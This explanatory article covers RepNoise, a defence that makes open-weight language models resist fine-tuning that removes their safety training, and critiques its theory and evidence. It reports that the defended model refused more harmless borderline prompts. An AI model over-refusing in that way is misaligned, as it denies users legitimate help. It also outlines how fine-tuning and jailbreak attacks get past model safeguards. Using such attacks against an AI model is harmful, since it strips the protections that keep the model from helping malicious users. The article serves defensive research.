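# Representation Noising (RepNoise): a defence of open-weight language models against harmful fine-tuning

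## Harmful fine-tuning and what a defence must achieve

Representation Noising (RepNoise) is a training method that aims to make a language model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. A developer applies it before publishing the model. It pushes the model's internal activity on harmful text towards random noise, so that later training on such text should have little to build on. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues introduced the method in *Representation Noising* in May 2024 and presented the work as a poster at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, on 12 December 2024. Domenic Rosati, the lead author, worked at Dalhousie University and the Vector Institute in Canada.

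*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) had already set out the conditions such a defence must meet, and RepNoise is an attempt to meet them. The earlier paper, which shares several authors with the RepNoise paper, first appeared in February 2024 and was published that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

### Open weights and fine-tuning

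A language model is a mathematical function that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. At each training step, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and the training program computes an error score, called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate controls the size of these adjustments. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of text, which is called pretraining, and then on smaller datasets with a particular purpose, which is called fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) report in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that the learning rate in fine-tuning is often 10 to 1,000 times lower than the pretraining average.

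A freshly pretrained model will continue almost any text, including instructions for fraud, so developers fine-tune it to refuse harmful requests. Further fine-tuning can undo this. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that a small amount of it largely removed the safeguards of Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened them somewhat.

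A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter inputs and outputs, watch accounts for abuse, and withdraw the model if it turns out badly. It loses these protections when it releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. People publish weights for good reasons, including outside scrutiny, on-site use with sensitive data that must not leave the premises, and adaptation to languages that large companies neglect. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a developer can put off releasing a model's weights but can never undo the release. The developer also no longer knows who uses the model or for what.

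Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but users can switch them off. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a developer who releases a model openly can control neither who has access to it nor its inputs and outputs. That leaves whatever protection the developer can build into the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and the concern is about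 highly motivated malicious actors.

### The attack and the attacker's budget

Rosati and colleagues define a harmful fine-tuning attack narrowly. The attacker holds the weights θ of a model M that refuses harmful requests, together with a dataset D of harmful prompts X and answers Y that comply with them. The attacker then runs ordinary fine-tuning, searching for weights that make the harmful answers likely:

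minimise over θ: E[ L(M(X; θ), Y) ], with (X, Y) drawn from D

Here L is the usual language-modelling loss and E is the average over the dataset. The defender decides in advance what counts as harmful by choosing a safety metric g, on which higher means more harmful, and a threshold φ. The metric might be the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, or a toxicity score from an automatic classifier. The attack succeeds if it pushes g(M) above φ.

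The defender acts once, before release. The attacker can then change anything, including the training procedure and the architecture. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* distinguishes two levels of resistance. Under strong resistance, the model never crosses φ, however long the attacker trains it. Under weak resistance, it crosses φ only after some minimum number of training steps, which the defender tries to raise beyond what the attacker's time or computing power allows. Weak resistance is the realistic goal. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make this difficult.

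The argument from cost assumes that the attacker has plenty of harmful data but cannot afford to train a large model from scratch. Rosati and his co-authors leave it to public controls on computing power to stop attackers who can. They consider supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on example answers, and set aside reinforcement learning and direct editing of the weights. The argument also assumes that no equally capable model without refusal training is available, since an attacker could just download that one. This did not hold for Llama 2, because its developer, Meta, published the plain pretrained model alongside the chat version. The work makes most sense as preparation for more capable models whose developers would release only a guarded version.

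Harmful fine-tuning is also a risk for closed models. Someone who steals the weights is in the same position as someone who downloads an open model. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service, however, still sees the training data and can refuse the job.

### The model, the dataset and the harmfulness score

Most of the experiments on RepNoise use Llama-2-7b-chat, a refusal-trained open-weight model with about seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. It is small and old by today's standards. The harmful text comes mainly from BeaverTails, a dataset of 333,963 question-answer pairs. Human annotators labelled each pair safe or unsafe and sorted the unsafe ones into 14 categories, such as animal abuse and violent crime. Rosati and colleagues kept the unsafe questions with unsafe answers. Their method also needs a safe answer to each question, so they had Llama-2-7b-chat write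 these and checked them with a classifier. This gave them 18,106 paired samples.

The same classifier supplies the metric g. It is a small version of DeBERTa, a language model suited to classifying text, and the team trained it on the BeaverTails labels. Its F1 score is 0.87, where 1 would mean that it flags every harmful answer and nothing else. To score a model, the team asks it unseen harmful questions and averages the classifier's values for the label "harmful" across the answers. This harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is worse. Llama-2-7b-chat scores 0.05 as released and 0.73 after a heavy attack.

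*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends setting the threshold φ at the guarded model's score before any attack, which here would be 0.05. A looser threshold would require only that an attack leave the defended model less harmful than it leaves an undefended one, but Rosati and his co-authors regarded that as a first research goal on difficult datasets, not as an actual defence.

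The score agrees fairly well with GPT-4's ratings of the same answers, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Its correlation with two standard moderation tools was much lower, at 0.42 for Perspective API and 0.17 for OpenAI's moderation service. The team had already judged such tools unsuited to question-answer pairs, partly because a harmful question can trigger them whatever the answer. Gibberish is not harmful, so a model that can no longer write also scores low, and low scores in later results are a good sign only if the model still writes fluently. For example, undefended Llama-2-7b-chat scored 0.00 after training at a learning rate so high that it lost its fluency.

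### Four conditions for immunization

That weakness is one reason resistance alone does not make a good defence. A developer could block most attackers by scrambling the weights at random, but this would also block everyone else. Rosati and colleagues therefore call a model immunized only if it meets four conditions taken from the earlier paper.

*Resistance* is necessary for a defence to address the attack at all. As already described, the defence should maximise the number of training steps an attacker needs before g exceeds φ. If an ordinary model starts writing phishing emails after an hour of training, an immunized one should still not write them when the attacker's money runs out.

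*Stability* means that, before any fine-tuning, the defended model performs about as well as the original on harmless tasks, such as summarising a news article. Otherwise people will prefer the undefended version, and developers will have little reason to release the defended one.

*Generalization* means that the defence works against harmful samples the defender has never seen. A defence needs this because attackers choose their own examples, which in practice will not match the defender's. In the easier, in-domain case, the defender trains on some toxic comments and the attacker uses others. In the cross-domain case, the defender trains on toxic comments and the attacker uses harmful questions and answers.

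*Trainability* means that honest users can still fine-tune the defended model for harmless tasks. A business that wants the model to turn database entries into readable sentences, for example, should reach the same quality in about the same number of steps as with the original model. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* calls this condition optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. One reason to require it anyway is that much of the value of open weights lies in adapting them. If a defence blocked that, many people with no bad intentions would work on removing it, and attackers could then use their tools too.

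The conditions conflict, especially trainability and resistance, because the defence has to slow harmful learning without impeding other learning. Researchers now use "model immunization" for a family of methods with this aim. These methods have not solved the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, found that existing methods still overfit to the attack settings used to optimise them.

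### What refusal training leaves in place

RepNoise was motivated by an explanation of why refusal training is so easy to undo. Three studies from late 2023 and early 2024 suggested that this training hides or bypasses a model's harmful abilities rather than removing them.

Jain and colleagues took small artificial models whose abilities they knew exactly, such as counting how often a given letter occurs in a string, and fine-tuned them to do something else. The old ability usually remained beneath a thin learned layer they called a "wrapper". A simple classifier could still extract the old answer from the model's internals, and a few steps of further training restored the old behaviour. Experiments on models trained on short children's stories supported the same conclusion.

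The second study came closer to real safety training. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT2-medium, an early language model, and found vectors in its weights that promote toxic words. They then trained the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations to prefer the non-toxic ones. Its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. The training had made many small changes across the layers, which together shifted the model's activity away from the regions that activate those vectors.

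Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, traced the safety behaviour of the Llama-2 chat models to about 3% of their weights. Freezing those weights preserved this behaviour only against minor changes to the model, perhaps because fine-tuning created new pathways that bypassed the old safeguards.

These results do not prove the same is true of chat models in general, because the first study used toy tasks and the second examined toxic wording in a model that had never learned to refuse anything. Still, the three results are consistent with each other and with how easily the attacks succeed. Rosati and colleagues concluded that a lasting defence should target the harmful material inside the model, whereas refusal training mostly changes whether the model uses it.

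### Representations and representation engineering

"Inside the model" here means in its representations. Each layer of a language model takes in a list of numbers for every token, multiplies it by the layer's weights, applies a fixed function and passes a new list on. These lists are called activations, or representations, of the text. GPT2-medium has 24 layers, and each list has 1,024 entries. Unlike the weights, the representations change with every input. The input affects the model's output only through them, so if the representations of a harmful question contained no useful information about the answer, the later layers would have none to use in producing it.

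Researchers had already learned to read and alter these numbers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, gave the practice its name, often shortened to RepE, and divided it into reading and control. To read a concept such as honesty, they ran a model on prompts that called for honest and for dishonest answers, recorded the activations, and looked for the direction in which the two sets differed. The component of a new activation along that direction indicates how strongly the concept is present. To control the concept, they changed the activations as the model ran, for example by adding the direction vector v to a representation R, or by removing the part of R that lies along v. Making a model more honest in this way raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points.

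The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author also worked on RepNoise, lists as an advantage of run-time steering that users can turn it on or off at will. This makes steering ineffective as a defence for open-weight models. It is an extra operation in the program that runs the model, and anyone who has the weights can write that program without it.

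RepE also includes methods that train the desired change into the weights, and RepNoise is one of them. It uses labelled examples of harmful text to retrain the model so that its representations of them resemble noise at every layer. It does not look for a single direction that represents harm. Because the change is in the weights, an attacker cannot omit it and has to train against it.

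## The training objective, term by term

RepNoise is ordinary fine-tuning with an unusual loss. Rosati and colleagues build that loss from three terms:

L = L_stability + w_noise · L_noise − w_ascent · L_ascent

The stability loss is the usual language-modelling loss on harmless text, and lowering it preserves what the model already does well. The noise loss measures how far the model's representations of harmful text are from random noise. The ascent loss is the language-modelling loss on harmful text. It has a minus sign in the objective, so training raises it and the model gets worse at predicting harmful answers.

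The weights w_noise and w_ascent set how much the noise and ascent losses count. Rosati and colleagues call them α and β, but their main formula puts α on the noise loss and their pseudocode puts it on the ascent loss, so it is safer to name the weights by function. The published settings are α = 1 and β = 0.001, but the appendix on hyperparameters treats 0.001 as the noise weight, while the appendix on probing treats it as the ascent weight. Anyone reproducing the method has to settle this first, because the two readings differ by a factor of a thousand on each term.

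### One training step

Each step starts from pairs of texts, one harmful and one harmless, that share the same question. For example, one question asks for tips on picking pockets. In the harmful text, the answer begins to give the tips, and in the harmless text, the answer is a refusal. The main defence uses 10,000 such pairs. Its harmless text therefore contains only harmful questions with safe answers, and no general conversation or writing.

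The program first computes the stability loss on the harmless text. It then computes the other two terms on the harmful text, leaving out the tokens that the two texts share, which are mainly the question. This exclusion is called the mask. The model still has to understand a harmful question to refuse it properly. Without the mask, the stability loss would train the model to handle the question well while the other two terms damaged its representations of the same words.

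Next the program runs the model on the harmful text and records the activations at every layer. In a model like Llama 2, each layer computes an update and adds it to a running total from the previous layer. RepNoise uses the update before this addition, because the totals are similar from one layer to the next, which makes it hard to tell what a particular layer contributes.

To compute the ascent loss, RepNoise applies the language-model head to the activations of all 32 layers of Llama-2-7b-chat and averages the losses of the resulting 32 predictions of the harmful answer. The head converts activations into a probability for every possible next token, and a language model normally applies it only to the last layer. If the ascent loss used only that final prediction, training could satisfy the term by changing the last few layers and leaving the rest intact.

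Raising the language-modelling loss is riskier than lowering it, because the loss cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. The ascent term could therefore grow until it outweighed the other two. To limit this, the program takes the logarithm of the average loss, so each further unit of increase improves the objective by less. Raising the loss from 20 to 40 improves the objective by 0.69, the same as raising it from 2 to 4.

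The noise loss compares the activations at each layer with random samples from a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The theory behind RepNoise uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence for this comparison, but computing that requires the full distribution of harmful representations, and the defender has only samples. Rosati and colleagues instead use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which can be computed from samples and used to calculate how to adjust the weights.

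A one-dimensional example shows how MMD works. Suppose each representation is a single number and the program has drawn two noise samples, 0.5 and −0.5. A function called a kernel scores the similarity of any two numbers. The Gaussian kernel of width 1 is

k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / 2)

It equals 1 when the numbers are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. With a for activations and n for noise samples, the squared MMD is

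MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(n, n′) − 2 · mean k(a, n)

The first two averages cover all pairs within a group, including each number paired with itself. The average for the two noise samples is 0.803. If harmful text produces the activations 3 and 3, their average similarity is 1 within the group and 0.023 with the noise, so the squared MMD is about 1.76. If training moves the activations to 0.6 and −0.4, the average is 0.803 within each group and 0.801 between them, and the squared MMD falls to about 0.005. Activations of 0 and 0 have the same mean as the noise, but the squared MMD is still about 0.04 because their spread differs.

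Real activations contain thousands of numbers per token, and RepNoise combines several kernels. With a single kernel of width 1, activations of 30 and 40 would register as equally unlike the noise, so training would get almost no signal to move them closer to it. MMD also compares whole groups rather than individual texts. In the example, one harmful text could always produce 0.6 and another always −0.4. The loss would be close to zero, but each text could still be identified from its activation.

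Finally, the program adds up the three terms and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the total. One pass through the 10,000 pairs takes 1 hour and 52 minutes on four A40 graphics processors, which Rosati and colleagues estimate would cost roughly $2.80 to rent. Applying the language-model head layer by layer accounts for most of the extra time over normal fine-tuning. An attack with 10,000 examples takes 26 minutes, so a defence run takes about four times as much computing time as the attack it should stop. This is a small expense for something a developer does once, but it excludes the search for good settings, for which the team defined a grid of 630 combinations.

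### Which parts the defence needs

Rosati and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and attacked each resulting model. The table gives harmfulness scores after the lightest of their main attacks (1,000 examples at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵) and the heaviest (10,000 examples at 8 × 10⁻⁵).

| Version | Lightest attack | Heaviest attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Full RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 |
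| Without the noise loss | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Without the ascent loss | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Without the mask | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| Without layer-wise ascent | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Without mask or layer-wise ascent | 0.36 | 0.78 |

In the original row labels, "w/ noise" could mean either "with only the noise loss" or "without the noise loss". According to the accompanying text, noise without ascent does worse than no defence at all. Only the row with 0.77 and 0.74 fits that, so "w/" must mean "without".

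On this reading, the ascent loss alone is enough to defend against the light attack, but defending against the heavy one also requires the noise loss. A model trained with the noise loss alone ended up far more dangerous under the light attack than an undefended one. Rosati and colleagues suggest that noising the representations without also destroying their predictive power may make them leaner, and therefore easier to train on.

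The evidence for these separate roles is thin. Each row is a single training run, and the full method also failed the heaviest attack when the team trained it from other random seeds. Results without the mask are especially erratic: after attacks with 1,000 examples, that version scored 0.67 at the middle learning rate but 0.09 at the highest. The best-supported result is that noise fails without ascent, because that version failed all three attacks the team ran on it.

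### What the model keeps and loses

The stability loss preserved the model's performance on standard tests. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, fell from 0.46 to 0.45, and none of the scores on the seven benchmarks that Rosati and colleagues ran changed by more than 0.02. This is better than one might expect, since the stability loss is computed only on safe answers to harmful questions. A low learning rate and a single pass through the data probably help by limiting how far the model drifts. Most of these tests, however, involve choosing between given answers, so they are weak evidence of how well the model writes.

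The defended model learned harmless tasks as well as the original did. The team used five datasets in which the model turns a description into a structured record, such as listing a racing game's title, release year and platforms from a sentence about it. They chose these tasks because Llama-2-7b-chat is bad at them without training. The score, ROUGE-1, measures word overlap with a reference answer. On the video-game data, the original model's score rose from 0.19 to 0.83 and the defended model's from 0.20 to 0.83. On the other four datasets, the final scores differed by at most 0.01. Training used the same learning rate as the heaviest attack, so RepNoise had not simply made the model unresponsive to training at that rate.

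These results support trainability for one family of tasks, but they are weaker evidence about training speed, which is also part of the condition. The team compared the models after a full pass through each dataset of 5,100 to 62,700 examples, and a defended model that learned slowly at first could have caught up by then.

The clearest drawback is that the model became more reluctant to answer harmless questions. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request for the definition of a bomb, and 200 unsafe prompts. With GPT-4 as the judge, full compliance with the safe prompts fell from 88% to 71%. Most of the drop came from partial refusals, in which the model gives some help but adds an ethical objection. These rose from 4% to 17%, while outright refusals rose from 8% to 11%. Compliance with the unsafe prompts fell from 8% to 5%, a difference that was not statistically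 significant.

Rosati and colleagues call the increase in refusals small, but the model fully answers nearly a fifth fewer of these borderline questions than before, which makes it noticeably less useful to a developer. The training data may explain this, because every harmless example is a safe reply to a harmful question, and none shows the model that a harmless question can contain an alarming word.

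### Relatives in representation engineering

Other researchers had already trained models with losses on the models' representations. The 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues that named representation engineering included LoRRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights until the model's representations match chosen targets. Several of the same researchers then worked on RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presented alongside a test of hazardous knowledge. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) extended RMU and used LoRRA for the training.

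RepNoise resembles the other methods more in how it works than in its origins. It takes its MMD step from non-transferable learning, a technique that Lixu Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021 to restrict a model to the uses its owner has authorised, and its paper does not cite the 2023 work on representation engineering. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless lists RepNoise with RMU and circuit breakers as "safety representation engineering", and adds a method of its own to the group. Another related method is Random Mapping, the first stage of TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a defence designed to survive fine-tuning that Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues presented in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024).

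| Method | Where training pushes harmful representations | Threat it was built for |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | Towards one fixed random vector of large size, in a few layers | Malicious users drawing on hazardous knowledge |
| Circuit breakers | To a right angle with the original representation | Jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusal training) |
| Random Mapping | Each token towards its own fixed random vector, in every layer | Fine-tuning, but only as the first stage of TAR |
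| Representation Bending | Away from the original representations and towards one another | Mainly jailbreaks |
| RepNoise | Towards a Gaussian distribution, in every layer | Harmful fine-tuning |

All five methods pair this push with a term that protects harmless behaviour. Circuit breakers and Representation Bending keep the representations of harmless text close to their original values. RepNoise and Random Mapping require only that the model still predict harmless text well, which leaves its internal representations freer to change.

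The methods disagree about whether randomness is useful. Zou and colleagues found a random target "neither necessary nor optimal" for circuit breakers, and noted that RMU's version needs extensive tuning of the vector's size. Their loss is the cosine similarity between the new and original representations of a harmful text, cut off at zero:

L_reroute = max(0, cos(r_new, r_original))

Once the two representations are at right angles, the loss is zero and stops pushing them apart. This suits a defence against jailbreaks, where the weights stay fixed and the defence only has to disrupt harmful processing while the model runs. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method cut the average success rate of a range of attacks from 38.1% to 3.8%. But rotating every harmful representation by 90 degrees would also satisfy the loss, while preserving all the differences between harmful texts. An attacker who can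 retrain the weights could in principle train the later layers to use the rotated representations.

Representation Bending moves even further from noise. One of its terms makes the representations of unsafe prompts similar to one another, because Yousefpour and colleagues want the model to refuse consistently rather than produce random output. They mention fine-tuning as a danger, but their main result, a reduction of up to 95% in attack success, is for jailbreaks.

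*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises methods that use random targets, such as RMU, for disturbing activations without regard to which features carry the unwanted knowledge, although harmful and harmless knowledge overlap inside the model. The noise loss in RepNoise is open to the same criticism. It treats the whole activation at each unmasked token as harmful, including whatever it encodes about grammar or everyday facts, and relies on the stability loss to repair the damage.

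Methods built for other threats do badly once an attacker fine-tunes the model. Tamirisa and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct's biosecurity knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The undefended model scored 70.5%, while guessing scores 25%. RMU lowered the score to 31.2%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it to an average of 64.9%. In a separate test of refusals, they fine-tuned models on harmful data and then tried jailbreaks, which succeeded 84.8% of the time against the model with circuit breakers and 72.5% against the one with ordinary refusal training.

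Random Mapping is the closest relative of RepNoise because it also uses Gaussian noise in every layer. On its own, it did little better than RMU, with a biosecurity score of 27.3% before the attacks and 61.6% after them. The RepNoise experiments used a different model and test, but the noise loss also failed there without the ascent loss. Random targets alone do not stop a model from relearning. Tamirisa and colleagues added a second stage that trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. This reduced the score after real attacks to 35.2%, but accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. RepNoise uses the ascent loss instead of simulated attacks, which makes training simpler and less compute-intensive, but the model is not exposed to attacks until after release.

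## Does it remove harmful information?

Rosati and colleagues claim that RepNoise not only resists attacks but also removes information about harmful text from the model, whereas refusal training leaves that information in place. If they are right, an attacker has to teach the model the information again, which should take more data and computing time than recovering information it still has.

### What removal means

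They define information as mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Here Z is the representation of a harmful text and Y is the harmful output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before seeing the representation, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose the next word of a harmful answer is equally likely to be any of four words, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. The mutual information I(Z; Y) is 2 bits if the representation identifies the word, 1 bit if it narrows the choice to two equally likely words, and zero if it doesn't help. Removing information means lowering I(Z; Y), and none is left when it reaches zero.

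The theory behind RepNoise also uses I(X; Z), the mutual information between the input text X and its representation Z. This measures how much information about the input the activations retain, whether or not that information helps to predict the answer.

### Theorem 1 in four steps

According to Theorem 1, the starting weights least likely to become harmful through fine-tuning are those that minimise I(X; Z), the mutual information between harmful text X and the model's internal representations Z of that text.

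1. Fine-tuning moves a model from its released weights θ₀ to weights θ* that predict harmful answers well. The defender wants a θ₀ from which training is unlikely to reach θ* in the time available. The chance of reaching it is called the transition probability.
2. This probability is the product of two factors. The static potential depends only on the harmful-text loss at θ₀ and θ*. Reachability depends on the paths between them, and Rosati and colleagues take it to shrink as the gradients (the slopes of the loss) along those paths grow.
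3. Making the model worse at predicting harmful text raises the loss at θ₀. According to the proof, this shrinks both factors and also lowers I(Z; Y).
4. The output depends on the input only through the representation, and processing cannot add information. This is the data processing inequality, I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z). Minimising I(X; Z) therefore limits what the output can reflect of the harmful input, which should raise the loss and make the transition less likely.

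The two factors come from Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018), in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, who wanted to predict when a network trained for one task can learn another. Rosati and colleagues simplify their formula to

p ≈ exp(−[L(θ*) − L(θ₀)]) · ∫ exp(−∫ ∇L(θₜ) dt) dθ

### Where the proof falls short

The static factor in the transition probability, exp(−[L(θ*) − L(θ₀)]), grows when the defence raises the starting loss, but step 3 needs it to shrink. Suppose the final loss is 1. With a starting loss of 2, the factor is exp(1), or about 2.7. If the defence raises the starting loss to 4, the factor becomes exp(3), or about 20.1, which is about seven times larger. This is not a copying error, because the formula in Achille and colleagues has the same sign. Training lowers the loss, and in their theory a larger drop makes the transition more likely.

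The argument could still work if reachability shrank fast enough to compensate. The proof assumes that a higher loss means larger gradients, but the theorem it cites for this is about loss and mutual information, not gradients. A model can have a high loss and still have small gradients. With the usual language-modelling loss, the gradient with respect to the model's output scores has length at most √2 for any one token, however badly the model predicts it.

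The original theory penalises paths whose speed does not match the gradient, so steep gradients are not obstacles in themselves. Ordinary gradient descent does match the gradient. Along its path, the benefit of the falling loss exactly cancels the penalty for steep gradients, and the path's probability depends only on a divergence term, which reflects whether neighbouring paths draw together or spread apart. The proof sets this term to zero, although Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that divergence might play a major role. It also drops the terms for randomness in training.

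Step 4 has a different weakness. The inequality sets only an upper limit on how much information about the input the output can use, and lowering that limit does not necessarily reduce the amount used. If the representation retains 10 bits about the input and the output uses 2, cutting the 10 to 6 need not affect the output. Only a cut to below 2 bits would force a change.

A model can have a high loss and still retain the information. For example, a model that always gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 99% has a loss of 4.6, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by guessing. Yet anyone who reverses its answers gets every question right. The ascent loss rewards such errors, so it can raise the model's loss while leaving the answers easy to recover.

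### Can a transformer lose information about its input?

Later work raises a more basic problem for the claim that RepNoise removes harmful information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that transformers, the type of network behind Llama 2 and most other language models, give different texts different representations, and that training preserves this property. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two texts with the same representation. They also built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from the activations.

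If the representation always identifies the input, then H(X | Z) is zero and I(X; Z) equals H(X). H(X) depends on the texts and not on the weights, so no defence could lower I(X; Z). The same reasoning applies to I(Z; Y), because someone who can work out the exact question from the activations knows as much about the answer as someone who has read the question. The proof holds under certain conditions, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that GPT-2 meets all of them. If a model defended with RepNoise meets them too, then RepNoise has removed no information under a strict reading of its own definition.

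RepNoise can still be useful, because mutual information counts every difference between two representations, however small, and does not measure how much work it takes to use that difference. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* distinguishes whether information is present from how hard it is to recover. The activations determine a single correct input, but computing it efficiently is difficult. An attacker with a limited budget faces the same kind of difficulty. It is therefore more defensible to claim that RepNoise makes harmful information harder to extract and use. Theorem 1 does not establish this, so the evidence for it is experimental.

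### Evidence that the defence is deep

Rosati and colleagues argue that RepNoise works because it changes the model at every depth, whereas weaker defences mainly change the last layers. Their main comparison is with a simpler defence they call adversarial loss, which combines the stability loss with an ascent loss on the model's final prediction but has no noise loss.

The researchers first measured how far each layer's weights were from those of a Llama-2-7b-chat model that a harmful fine-tuning attack had already broken. The distances were largest in the last layers for adversarial loss, but more evenly spread across layers for RepNoise. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot be certain what these distances mean, since a large change in weights may have little effect on what a layer computes.

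A more informative experiment froze parts of the model during the defence, so that RepNoise could not change them, and then attacked the defended model. The table gives the harmfulness scores.

| Layers frozen during the defence | 1,000 examples at 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples at 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 examples at 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Language-model head | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
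| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Layers 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Freezing the earliest layers destroyed the defence, while freezing a similar number of late layers made almost no difference. The number of trainable layers therefore cannot explain the result, and changes in the early layers do seem necessary. The intermediate results are hard to trust because single runs differ so much. Freezing only the last layer raised the score after 10,000 examples to 0.67, but freezing layers 20 to 31, which should include that layer, left it at 0.13. Even a clear result would show where the defence acts, but not whether it removes information or only disrupts its use.

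The team next applied the language-model head to every layer and measured the probability it gave to 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. Adversarial loss made harmful text less likely mainly towards the last layer, while RepNoise made it less likely fairly evenly across all layers. This is weak evidence that RepNoise removes harmful information, because the layer-wise ascent loss trains the model to do almost exactly this. The result confirms that the training worked, but the yes-or-no example shows how a model can give the right answer a low probability and still have full information about it.

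Finally, Rosati and colleagues plotted the last layer's activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. After RepNoise, the harmful texts lay much closer together than in the other models, and the researchers saw no meaningful structure among them. But the plot shows only two directions of a representation with thousands of dimensions. Harmful and harmless texts also remained separable along one of those two directions, so RepNoise had not removed the distinction between them.

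### What the probes found

Linear probes test for that distinction directly. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations, in this case whether a text is harmful. Rosati and colleagues ran 15,000 BeaverTails examples through each model, half of them unsafe, and averaged the activations at each layer. They trained the probe on 80% of the examples, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with ten random seeds.

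The probe results in the main text come from an earlier RepNoise model, trained with β = 4. The probe was significantly less accurate on that model than on the original or on the one defended with adversarial loss (p < 5 × 10⁻¹²), which the team took as evidence that RepNoise removes information and adversarial loss does not. On the model behind the headline results, which uses β = 0.001, the probe's average accuracy was only 0.003 lower than on the original, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065).

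The β = 4 setting was also much worse at resisting attacks. After the heaviest of the main attacks it scored 0.65, compared with 0.12 for the headline model and 0.73 for no defence. The paper is inconsistent about which loss β weights, but its appendix on probing also reports higher resistance for the 0.001 setting. If removal were the reason for the resistance, the model with the clearest sign of removal should also have been the most resistant, but it was not.

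Rosati and colleagues note that a probe can pick up spurious correlations, such as the typical wording of a refusal, so high accuracy need not mean that the model itself uses the information. Low accuracy does not show that the information is gone, because a linear classifier misses anything that the activations encode in a more complicated way. The probe also tests only whether a text can be classified as harmful. A model needs to know that a text about pickpocketing is harmful in order to refuse, but this is different from knowing how to pick a pocket. The probe's accuracy could therefore stay the same after a defence erased every useful detail, or fall even though the details remained.

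The team also probed models after attacks. Probe accuracy did not rise when an attack made the original Llama-2-7b-chat harmful, which suggests that the attack used information the model already had. It did not rise after an attack on a RepNoise model either, and on the headline model it fell by another 0.006. Rosati and colleagues infer that the attack failed to restore what the defence had removed. But accuracy also stayed flat on the original model, where the attack succeeded, so a flat result cannot show that an attack has failed.

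### Training on harmless data

Another approach is to retrain the defended model on data without harmful answers and see whether it starts giving harmful answers anyway. Rosati and colleagues used two such tests from a 2023 study by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. The first, identity shifting, trains the model on ten harmless examples in which it plays an absolutely obedient assistant. The second trains it on Alpaca, a set of 52,002 ordinary instructions with answers. GPT-4 rated the models' answers to harmful questions from 1 (harmless) to 5 (completely harmful), before and after training.

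| Harmless training data | Undefended model | RepNoise model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity shifting | 1.02 → 4.2 | 1.03 → 3.4 |
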